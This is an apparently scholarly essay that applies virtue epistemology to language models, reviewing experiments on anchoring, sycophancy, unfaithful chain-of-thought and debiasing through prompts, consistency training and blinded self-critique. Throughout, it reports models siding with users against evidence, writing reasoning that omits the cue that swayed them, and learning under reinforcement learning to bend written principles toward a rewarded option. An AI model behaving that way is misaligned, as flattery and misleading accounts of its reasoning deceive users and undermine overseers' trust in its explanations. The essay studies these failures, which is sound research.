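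This was a small test of three models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered almost all of their mathematical answers, but GPT-5.4 Mini recovered only half. The restored reasoning had previously led to the right answer, so a model could have copied its conclusion without relying on the steps. But copying was possible in both tasks, so it does not explain why the pathology answers were so much harder to recover.

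An answer can depend on its chain even if the chain is unfaithful. A common test of faithfulness removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that reasoning is faithful if the answer depends on it. On the human-labelled chains, Angdembay and colleagues found the reverse. Among chains with right answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful chains and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. They suggest that a model that can solve a problem can still find the answer when a step is missing. An answer the model could not reach by itself may depend more on the exact text supporting it.

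### Whether rationalization requires a motive

In everyday speech, people who rationalize usually have something to protect, such as a flattering view of themselves or a decision they do not want to reverse. If rationalizing requires such a motive, it is hard to say whether a language model can do it. Researchers who study models use the word more loosely. Mirtaheri and Belkin write about "motivated reasoning", but they count a response as motivated whenever the model switches to the hinted option. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also had no obvious motive for denying that the position of the stockings had influenced them.

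A definition that doesn't mention motive might say that people rationalize when the reasons they give did not produce their answer. This covers the shoppers but misses cases in which the reasoning does help produce the answer. Suppose a manager tells an accountant that profits were about 5 million. She works through the books, makes a series of doubtful choices about what to include, and arrives at 5 million. Her calculation produced that figure, but if the manager had said 6 million, she would have made different choices and arrived at 6 million. This looks like rationalization even if she had no wish to please him and assumed he was right. The mathematical answers in Islam and colleagues' experiment may be similar, since the user's claim seems to have distorted the reasoning that led the models to wrong answers.

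It is therefore more useful to ask whether the reasoning would have supported a different answer if the cue had named one. An experimenter could test this by hinting at each wrong option. If the model argues for each one without mentioning the hint, the hint determines the answer and the reasoning is a rationalization, even if its steps help produce the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin already hinted at every option, so researchers could run this test on their chains.

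This criterion also separates rationalization from simply not mentioning a source. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B chose option E for an algebra problem. When a hint pointed to the correct answer, B, the model wrote a derivation of B in which each step looked sound, and did not mention the hint. The chain was unfaithful because it left out something that had changed the answer. But the derivation may not have been a rationalization, since knowing the answer to a problem can help a person find a proof. If the model would have failed to derive a wrong option, its reasoning was a check on the hint.

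Redwood Research's results suggest that such checking is common. Models followed right hints more often than wrong ones, which would be surprising if they built a case for whatever option the hint named. They were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points across the 30 models. The difference fell to 19 points when the researchers left out questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. A model that has found good reasons for an answer may have less need to cite the hint, although it might not have found those reasons without the hint.

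None of these experiments shows that a model omits a cue in order to mislead anyone, so they don't establish that models deceive their readers. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends thinking of a chain-of-thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model with difficult tasks than as an account of how it reached its answer. On that view, omitting a cue is not a false statement, but it will still mislead a reader who takes the chain for a complete account. Training that rewards agreement could give a model something closer to a motive to mislead readers.

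Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity when it is told to justify an answer differs from its activity when a cue biases its reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on chains of thought that models wrote after being told to answer first and then justify the answer. These probes did not identify the chains that human annotators had labelled unfaithful, but probes trained on cases where an unmentioned hint had changed the answer did so for some models. Asking a model to defend a given answer may therefore be a poor way to study how cues bias its reasoning.

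## Whether the steadiness comes from reflection or from prompts, training and setting

A language model that keeps its answer despite a cue may not have reflected at all. Someone may have written a warning into the prompt, developers may have trained the model to ignore such cues, or another system may have removed the cue before the model saw the question. Researchers have tested all three, and the results help show how much of a model's steadiness comes from its own reflection.

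### Warnings and other instructions

Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring questions. This instruction lowered the anchoring score on all five questions, by 0.015 on average. The average score was 0.163, so about nine tenths of the effect remained. A result at least this strong would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the instruction did nothing (*p* = .057). The score fell for five of the seven models but rose for DeepSeek-V3.

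Kraishan contrasts this with extra reasoning, which did not reliably reduce anchoring. The contrast is weak because the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 0.015 from reasoning too. It is also unclear why restating the numbers would help. A useful control would have the models restate something else, such as the names in the question.

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies for anchoring on two small models that do not reason by default. The table shows the share of questions with a clear anchoring effect.

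| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully before answering | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Answer, then improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set a standard for the answer, then rethink | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last instruction reduced anchoring overall, and only in Llama. In both models, it reduced anchoring when the number came from a related question, such as whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords. When the number had nothing to do with the question, anchoring rose from 29 to 33 per cent of questions in Llama and from 35 to 50 per cent in Qwen. A model that had learned to spot irrelevant information should have done best with the unrelated numbers.

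Naming the bias may not help either. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120B on an index where 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The median was 0 for facts the model knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, and telling the model which effect was being tested did not reduce anchoring. Knowledge seems to have protected the model on the known facts, while using the anchor for invented quantities was arguably reasonable because the model had no other information.

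The same warning can work on one task and fail on another. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score a summary from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the summary was a revision, along with a made-up low score for an earlier attempt.

| Instruction | Without the note | With the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
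| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Reasoning raised the score without the note but hardly changed it with the note, so the gap between the two grew. The warning left the gap about the same. These figures come from a single summary. On a second task, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages by whether they complied with a company's rules. A note with a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74 per cent with or without the note.

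An instruction can also make a model overcorrect. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt gave both sides in full, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. The models had to say whom they sided with in one word, without reasoning. GPT-4.1's log-odds of supporting a position were 9.3 higher when it belonged to the user. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, its log-odds were 5.9 lower for the user's position, so it favoured the other person. Qwen2.5-7B remained strongly biased towards the user whatever the instruction. The instructions did not specify how large the bias was.

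### Considering the opposite

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested whether considering the opposite helps language models as it helps people, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes more triples and learns whether each one fits. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6 and the rule is "any increasing numbers". A player who suspects the rule is "increasing even numbers" learns little from trying 8, 10 and 12, but trying 3, 5 and 7 would show the guess is wrong.

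One instruction was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Another was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The table averages the results for three Qwen3 models, which Jhaveri and colleagues tested with thinking on and off. The ratio is the number of triples that contradicted the model's current guess divided by the number that fitted it, so a higher ratio means less confirmation bias.

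| Instruction | Found the rule, thinking off | Found the rule, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Try opposites | 24% | 48% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Look for two rules | 10% | 53% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Thinking helped the models find the rule, but without a further instruction, a smaller share of the triples they proposed could prove their guess wrong than with thinking off. The higher share with thinking off may be partly accidental, since a model that answers immediately may break its own guessed rule by mistake. The instructions worked much better with thinking on, and looking for two rules reduced success with thinking off. Like Stanovich and West's more able students, the models had an ability they did not fully use until prompted.

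This experiment included no irrelevant cue, so it does not show that considering the opposite would reduce anchoring or sycophancy. The instructions also gave the models a procedure to follow instead of only urging caution. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) had similar success with stereotypes when models revised their answers by following steps borrowed from psychology.

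Asking for several answers at once has been less successful. In tests of anchoring, hindsight bias and other biases, Jhang asked recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for five weighted estimates instead of one. Only 11 of the 45 planned tests came out as predicted, and only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance. That effect was harmful, because gpt-oss-120b became less sure of outcomes described in the prompt as having already happened.

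### Training a model to ignore cues

An instruction has to be in the prompt every time, whereas training changes the model itself. The best-known method for situational biases is bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
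2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give the saved reasoning and answer in response to the question with the cue.
4. Test it on new questions, including some with kinds of cue that were not in the training.

Let *x*₀ be the question without the cue and *x* the same question with it. The model first draws a chain *z* and an answer *y* from P(*z*, *y* | *x*₀). Training then adjusts the model to reduce

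−log P(*z*, *y* | *x*),

which makes the same chain and answer more likely when the cue is present. Nobody needs to know the right answer. If the model was wrong without the cue, it learns to give the same wrong answer with it, so the method directly trains stability, not accuracy.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on cues in which a user suggests an answer. They gave a control model the same amount of extra training on questions without cues. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

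| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training nearly eliminated the effect of the cue it targeted and reduced the effects of most others. It did not reduce the effect of option order, perhaps because that cue contains no text to ignore. The model seems to have learned to disregard certain kinds of text, which is a narrower skill than watching for its own errors. Training on answers alone also helped when the model reasoned, reducing the average effect of untrained cues by 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for training that included chains of thought.

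GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also trained models to have the same internal activations with and without the cue. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, and neither made the models less accurate on ordinary questions. They kept Gemini's thinking switched off, so its greater steadiness did not depend on a long chain of thought.

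Consistency training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. The model trains on saved reasoning that it wrote without the cue, so it can learn to stop mentioning a cue that still sways it, as Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. When their answers switched to the one the cue favoured, both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue much less often after training than before. Some of this drop could be due to selection, since the cues that still work after training may be ones the models rarely mentioned in the first place.

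Imran and colleagues' alternative rewards the model only for how often it gives the favoured answer. Let *p* be the share of sampled replies that follow the cue, and *p*₀ the share that give the same answer when there is no cue. Each reply to the prompt with the cue earns a reward of

*r* = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*),

where *T* is 1 if the reply follows the cue and 0 if it does not. If *p* is 0.40 and *p*₀ is 0.05, a reply that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that resists it earns +0.14. The reward does not depend on whether the chain mentions the cue. On cues outside the training, this method reduced yielding in both models without significantly reducing how often they mentioned the cue. The original method did not reduce average yielding to those cues in GPT-OSS-20B. The new method needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 examples for the original, but far more computation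 per question.

### Training that rewards a particular answer

Training can also create the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on people's ratings increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30 of 100 sampled replies, including 5 of the 10 that raters like best. Training it to imitate those ten would raise its rate of agreement to about 50 per cent.

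A model trained in this way may also learn to argue for whatever the training rewards. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B to prefer one of two options. One set of questions offered a reward now or a larger one later, and another offered a safe option or a risky one. The model reasoned before every answer. Howe and Carroll then gave it written principles that favoured the opposite option.

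As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less. It increasingly misread them or played them down to justify the option it had learned to prefer. This happened whichever option the training rewarded. By the criterion in the previous section, this looks like rationalization, because reversing the reward reversed the conclusion the reasoning supported. But the influence here came from the model's training, so removing a sentence from the prompt would not remove it.

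Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on the five-point scale. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the same chains, and the two ratings were within a point of each other in 46 cases. The prompt may have contributed to the effect, since the model being tested had to say which answer it thought was correct before working through the principles. On Nagel's account, this would encourage the model to defend that answer. When the prompt simply told the model to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

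The training rewarded a fixed preference, while most reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to rationalize, but it does not show how often ordinary training does so.

### Correction by a second model

Christian and Mazor reduced sycophancy more by giving the models the verdict of a blinded copy than by giving them any of the instructions. The copy was the same model, but it saw the two sides of the dispute labelled with random letters and did not know which was the user's. The original models accepted its verdict about 80 per cent of the time.

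Some sycophancy remained, as GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 per cent of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they could see an unbiased answer and overrode it. This conclusion may be too strong, because a model that combined the copy's verdict with its own leaning towards the user would show the same difference.

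The copy is useful because its prompt lacks the cue, but it has the same training as the original. A critic with different training might catch errors that a copy would repeat. In one of Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, had labelled wrongly. The table shows how many of these errors GPT-4.1 corrected.

| Instruction | Earlier label hidden | Earlier label shown |
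|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Disregard earlier labels | 29.7% | 22.5% |

When GPT-4.1 had no special instruction, showing it the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections it made. Reasoning helped, but when the label was visible it did little more than offset this drop. A second model is a much better check if it is not shown the first model's answer.

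These figures exaggerate how good a critic GPT-4.1 was, because they leave out the 219 messages that the smaller model had labelled correctly. With the earlier labels hidden, GPT-4.1 labelled 215 of all 441 messages correctly when it answered directly and 231 when it reasoned. When it reasoned, it correctly labelled 34 more of the messages that the smaller model had got wrong, but mislabelled 18 more of those the smaller model had got right.

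Neither experiment tests whether an exchange of arguments between models with different views works better than one model reasoning alone. Unlike people in a discussion, a blinded copy does not raise objections, and GPT-4.1 saw only the smaller model's label, without an argument for it.

### Borrowed steadiness

In his reply to situationism, Pritchard argues that intellectual success depends partly on the environment, which he calls epistemic dependence. A visitor who asks a passer-by for directions can come to know the way, even though much of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Surroundings can also prevent knowledge. On Pritchard's view, someone who clearly sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes does not know that it is a barn, because she could easily have been wrong.

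Alfano and Skorburg argue that a person's surroundings can support her character and sometimes form part of it. For instance, a scientist may stay open-minded partly because her colleagues keep challenging her. This is sometimes called scaffolded virtue. On this view, a model's steadiness could still be a virtue even if it depends on a blinded copy or a warning in the prompt.

A critic could reply that the researchers supplied this steadiness. When the warning protected GPT-4.1 from the wrong labels, they had already identified the bias, predicted where it would occur and told the model what to disregard. Doris and Amaya's objection to Sosa applies here, since the model's success depended on a condition it had not chosen and may not have recognised as important.

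The other side can answer that people's steadiness also depends on outside help, and that people would have few virtues if such help disqualified a trait from being one. Teachers mark exams without seeing the students' names because good intentions are not enough to keep them fair. A habit of considering the opposite still belongs to the person who has it, even if she learned it from a teacher.

Sosa's distinction between seat and situation makes the dispute more precise. Training changes the network that a model uses in every conversation, so resistance gained through training belongs to the model's seat. A warning or a blinded copy is part of its situation. Jhaveri and colleagues used instructions to produce a behaviour and then trained models on it, which moved the habit from situation to seat. The trained models showed less confirmation bias in a different discovery task and corrected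 mistakes in mathematics better.

Resistance that comes from training is therefore more plausibly the model's own, but it may still be too narrow to count as a virtue. Consistency training did not reduce bias from the order of options, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that biases often return when the context changes. Alfano raised the same problem about people whose open-mindedness depends on a good mood.

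Seeking help against bias deserves some credit that merely receiving it does not, as when a teacher who recognises that she might be biased asks for exams without names on them. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for consulting a blinded copy of itself about decisions such as whether to approve a loan. When the prompt told it to ignore the person's race and gender, it used the tool 24 per cent of the time. Without such an instruction, it used the tool only 3 per cent of the time, although race and gender were still affecting its decisions.

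## What reflective intellectual virtue would require of a machine

A pocket calculator gives the same answer whatever its user expects, but nobody would say that it has good judgment. A system can be steady because it has no way to register a cue, because its developers trained it to ignore that cue, or because it reflects. A candidate standard for reflective virtue has four conditions:

1. Steadiness: irrelevant cues rarely change the system's answers, across many kinds of situation.
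2. Detection: the system stays steady because it notices that a cue is influencing it, or is likely to, and corrects for this.
3. Faithfulness: the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.
4. Concern for truth: it aims to get the answer right, and not just to please someone or earn a reward.

### What the virtue theories require

Reliabilists require only steadiness and accuracy, and so does Sosa's animal knowledge. His reflective knowledge also requires something close to detection, because a person must judge whether conditions suit her competence, though she can do so without identifying the particular cue.

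Responsibilists add a concern for truth. Ohlhorst explains in *Virtues for AI* that, on their view, this motive can operate either when a person acquires and maintains a virtue or when she exercises it. Developers may well want accurate answers when they train a model, but that is their motive, not the model's. Zagzebski also requires the virtuous person to succeed in reaching the truth, so her theory requires steadiness too. It does not require faithfulness, since, as Brogaard (2023) points out, she does not require people to know by introspection what their beliefs are based on.

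Detection matters most to virtues that correct a known failing, such as Roberts and West's self-vigilance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, Miranda Fricker's corrective testimonial justice. A listener with this virtue stays aware of prejudice that can lead her to give a speaker less credit than he deserves, and compensates for it. *Dual Virtues for AI* (2023) defines responsibilist virtue in general as excellence in slow, controlled thinking, and includes monitoring as part of it.

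The best case for faithfulness comes from virtues that benefit other people. Jason Kawall complains that virtue epistemologists neglect such virtues, such as honesty and the ability to explain one's reasons. A model could therefore judge well but give a poor account of how it reaches its judgments.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about machine reflection can argue as follows:

1. A model has a reflective virtue only if it stays steady because it detects irrelevant influences and corrects for them.
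2. In most cases where reasoning removes a bias, the written reasoning shows no sign that the model detected one.
3. If the model had detected the bias, its written reasoning would usually show it.
4. Therefore, in most of these cases, the model's steadiness does not come from a reflective virtue.

The evidence for premise 2 is that corrected chains mostly work through the question without commenting on the suggested answer. That finding comes from three small models, so it may not hold for current reasoning models.

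Premise 3 is the weakest. Chains of thought often omit a cue that changed the answer, and if a bias can operate without appearing in the text, a correction presumably can too. A sceptic who doesn't trust the chains to report bias therefore cannot treat the absence of a reported correction as proof that the model detected nothing. Human virtue may not require explicit detection either. Dennis Whitcomb and colleagues describe intellectual humility as attending to one's limitations and owning them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this attention rests, on their account, on an implicit sensitivity to one's own dispositions. Similarly, an experienced driver steers against a crosswind without thinking about it. But anyone who claims that a model detects biases without reporting them needs evidence from outside the chain of thought, because otherwise the claim could never be shown to be false.

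Another objection is that people rarely meet the standard. Professional philosophers who had been told to reflect were still strongly affected by framing. Benjamin Sherman doubts that people can cultivate Fricker's virtue, because they already think the trust they place in others is reasonable. A listener who thought she had given someone too little credit would already have changed her mind. This is a reason not to rank models below people, but it does not show that models have the virtue, since a situationist would conclude that neither people nor models have it.

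A reliabilist can accept the whole argument and deny that it matters much. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to an algebra problem, but the model's skill at algebra leads it to the correct one. If models can have beliefs at all, this looks like apt belief, and the skill looks like a virtue of the same kind as good eyesight, which does not have to detect its own errors. The sceptic's conclusion still stands, because this kind of virtue is not reflective.

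### Looking for detection inside the network

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for self-monitoring in a model's internal activity. It tested one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and update them by monitoring itself. The paper stresses that meeting this indicator would not prove that a model is conscious.

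The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with two competing answers. A prompt might state that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. For other questions, the models had to identify what a pronoun referred to. The models reasoned before answering.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues treated a belief as a representation of a possible answer in the network's activity. To measure its strength, they copied activity from many points in the reasoning into a separate run of the model and recorded how often the resulting text named that answer. Their score was the frequency for the model's original answer minus the frequency for the suggested answer, so a positive score means the text named the original more often. When the prompt simply asserted a wrong answer, the median score fell from 0.45 to −0.35 in Gemma and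 from 0.61 to 0.21 in Llama. Attributing the wrong answer to an encyclopedia lowered the score more than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post.

Next, they strengthened the representation of the answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the model's preference in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A shift counted even if the final answer stayed the same.

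To test self-monitoring, the researchers graded the strength of each belief as low, medium or high. They showed each model 30 questions labelled with these levels, without explaining what the labels meant, and had it label new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time on factual questions and 34 to 43 per cent on pronoun questions, where Llama did no better than chance. The researchers also inserted a representation of the suggested answer into the network without changing the question's text. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled that answer "high" 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent.

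Gemma's labels therefore depended on its internal state and not just on the wording of the question. But the inserted activity may have worked like an extra mention of the suggested answer, in which case Gemma was reading the question differently rather than observing itself. The test also covered only the strength of a belief, not its cause. A person can know that she is confident without knowing that a stray number made her so, and she would need the second kind of knowledge to detect the bias. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave open how monitoring might update a model's beliefs. If researchers could find a signal that a cue was distorting the answer, they could suppress that signal and see whether the bias came back.

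### Repeating the same mistake

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested what models do once they know something has gone wrong. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the widget problem described earlier. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right answer that a person could reach by thinking. The models had to invent four new questions in half of the 64 sessions, and find four existing trick questions that were not already in the test in the other half.

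When a question failed, the model had to explain why, write itself some advice and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23 per cent at first to 44 per cent after a retry. That sounds like successful reflection, but a second attempt would help even if the model had learned nothing from the first. If *p* is the chance that any attempt succeeds, the expected share after one retry is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*.

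With *p* at 0.23, this is about 41 per cent, close to the actual figure. The two tasks differed, however:

| Task | Valid at first | Expected from a fresh attempt | Valid after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 49% | 60% |

The expected figures are rough, because they assume that every model and every question had the same chance of success. Judging by them, reflection seems to have helped models find questions but not invent them. A plain instruction to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice the models wrote for themselves.

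Of the retries that failed, 85 per cent had the same kind of fault as the previous attempt. Some faults were very common, and Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that this alone would produce 75 per cent repetition. The difference is modest, but a model that had understood its mistake should have repeated it less than 75 per cent of the time. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly wrote that it was not part of the test, and chose it again on the next attempt.

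Reasoning models had no advantage. By the per-model averages, both they and the other models gained about 22 percentage points.

The study has some weaknesses. Three language models did the marking, and a question failed if any of them objected. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human markers, so some of the repeated faults may not have been real. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment involved no irrelevant cue. The researchers also told the models which questions had failed, so the experiment tests correction better than detection.

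Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, likewise found significant limitations when they tested 16 models on what they call meta-reflection. The model repeatedly chooses between two options, only one of which is rewarded, and the rewarded option switches after a fixed number of turns, so a model that detects the pattern can switch in time. But the pattern is in the game, not in the model's own thinking, so a model could fail this test and still be good at monitoring itself.

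### Whether virtuous behaviour is enough

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a functionalist view of virtue in AI agents. They argue that an agent should be competent, make claims that others can check and prove wrong, and behave in ways that show epistemic virtues, including truthfulness, intellectual humility and a readiness to revise beliefs. They hold that an agent that reliably behaves in these ways does the same job as a virtuous person "regardless of their internal states".

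This drops detection and concern for truth as separate conditions but keeps faithfulness. Marchal and colleagues want an agent to report how it really reached a conclusion, and complain that current chains of thought can be plausible explanations of an answer fixed in advance. Whether a report is faithful depends on what happened inside the system, so they cannot ignore inner processes altogether. Researchers can still investigate these processes partly through behaviour, by changing a cue and seeing whether the answer changes.

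Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, state the opposing demand. They adapt several philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, including one based on Zagzebski's work. Under this definition, a model *M* knows a proposition *p* if and only if

- *p* is true,
- *M* believes *p*, meaning that it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives, and
- the cause of *M*'s belief is "motivated only by truthfulness".

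Suppose a user suggests an answer that happens to be right, and a model adopts it confidently because training has rewarded agreement. The model does not know the answer by this definition, although its reply may be identical to that of a model that worked the answer out. The word "only" makes the definition very demanding. A chemist who wants both the truth and a prize might fail to know her own results if hoping for the prize helped cause her belief.

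Fierro and colleagues say it is an open question how to test whether a model's prediction is an act of intellectual virtue. They suggest tracing an answer to its training data and checking whether the model can tell reliable data from unreliable data, or looking inside the network to distinguish recall from guessing. These methods could show that an answer has a good source, which is closer to what a reliabilist wants than to evidence of a motive.

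They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. A virtue-based definition of knowledge appealed to 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists. Only 11 per cent of the philosophers thought that language models know things, and 54 per cent thought that they do not. The philosophers were more evenly divided on whether models could know things in theory, with 24 per cent saying yes and 33 per cent saying no. The models have improved greatly since 2024, so opinions may have changed.

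Current models may not care about truth. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on people's ratings rewards a model for sounding reliable, which leaves it indifferent to whether it is right. The argument applies less well to reasoning models, which developers train largely on problems with checkable answers. Even so, Marchal and colleagues describe the accuracy of today's agents as instrumental, since an agent may check a citation only to earn a reward.

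But where a motive came from does not settle what it is a motive for. Teachers praise children for getting sums right, and some of those children come to care about mathematics. A better test would separate evidence from approval, as Atwell and colleagues tried to do when they compared a user's opinion with a third party's. A functionalist also has reason to care about the result, because it predicts how the model will behave with mistaken users.

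### Virtues that cover only one subject

A model might resist users' opinions in mathematics but give in to them elsewhere. Similarly, o3-mini rarely abandoned a right answer to side with a user, but it yielded more often on questions with no agreed answer.

Reliabilists can accept such a trait, since they define a virtue relative to a field and a set of conditions. Responsibilists usually want more. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) quotes Alfano's list of the core claims of virtue ethics, one of which is that a person with a virtue responds to the relevant reason in most contexts. The list also distinguishes high-fidelity virtues, which allow nearly certain predictions of behaviour, from low-fidelity virtues, which allow only weak ones. By that standard, o3-mini's resistance to users has high fidelity within a small area.

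However, a model's apparent resistance to a user's opinion may just be skill at mathematics, because once the model has solved an equation, the opinion has little left to influence. We wouldn't call a person independent-minded for refusing to agree that 7 × 8 is 54. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, assesses AI systems one virtue at a time and expects people to have a lasting advantage in intellectual autonomy.

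A narrow trait supports situationism only when a trivial change in the situation disrupts it. The difference between an equation and a moral dilemma is not trivial, because only the equation has steps that a model can check. A model that is steady on equations but not on dilemmas therefore has a limited competence. The consistency training described in the previous section, however, did not reduce the effect of option order. The order of options is trivial, so this result does support situationism.

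Researchers can also make almost any trait look consistent by describing it narrowly enough. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait as a score on some measure of behaviour, and call a model consistent if its results stay close to that score over a given set of inputs, so the verdict depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. In their tests of older models, truthfulness was steady in some contexts, but in others it matched the truthfulness of the model's earlier replies in the conversation. Researchers could guard against convenient descriptions by specifying the trait in advance and then testing it with new cues. Zagzebski thinks that evidence should decide how finely to divide the virtues, but prefers broad ones where possible.

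Narrowness also limits how far people should trust a model. Ohlhorst writes that Simion and Kelp consider an AI system trustworthy if it fulfils its function, and that their critics say such functions cover only particular domains. If the critics are right, a good record in mathematics gives a user little reason to rely on the same model for advice about a quarrel with a colleague.

### Whether habitual rationalization is a vice

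Suppose two models adopt a user's wrong answer equally often. One gives only the answer, while the other argues persuasively for it without mentioning the user's opinion. The second seems worse, even though both are equally unsteady, because it gives readers apparent reasons to believe something false.

Quassim Cassam's work on intellectual vices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, helps to explain the difference. Cassam describes vices as traits that impede effective and responsible inquiry. If impeding inquiry in this way is enough to make a trait a vice, habitual rationalization can be one even in a system with no motive to mislead. Cassam also counts as vices some ways of thinking, such as wishful thinking, and some attitudes, such as a reckless and flippant disregard for truth. That attitude involves feelings that models may not have, so a model's rationalization is better classed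 as a way of thinking.

Someone who thinks virtue requires good motives could reply that vice requires a bad motive, or at least a culpable lack of a good one. On that view, a model that rationalizes without any interest in the outcome has a defect like short-sightedness, and lacks a virtue without having a vice. This reply would also excuse many people, including Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

The disposition also has to be stable. A model that occasionally argues for a hinted answer has not shown a habit, and sometimes it may only be checking whether the hint is right. Howe and Carroll's trained model, which learned to bend written principles, is a better candidate for a stable disposition, but that was one small model and two sets of choices. If steadiness in mathematics is too narrow to be a virtue, this behavior may also be too narrow to call a vice.
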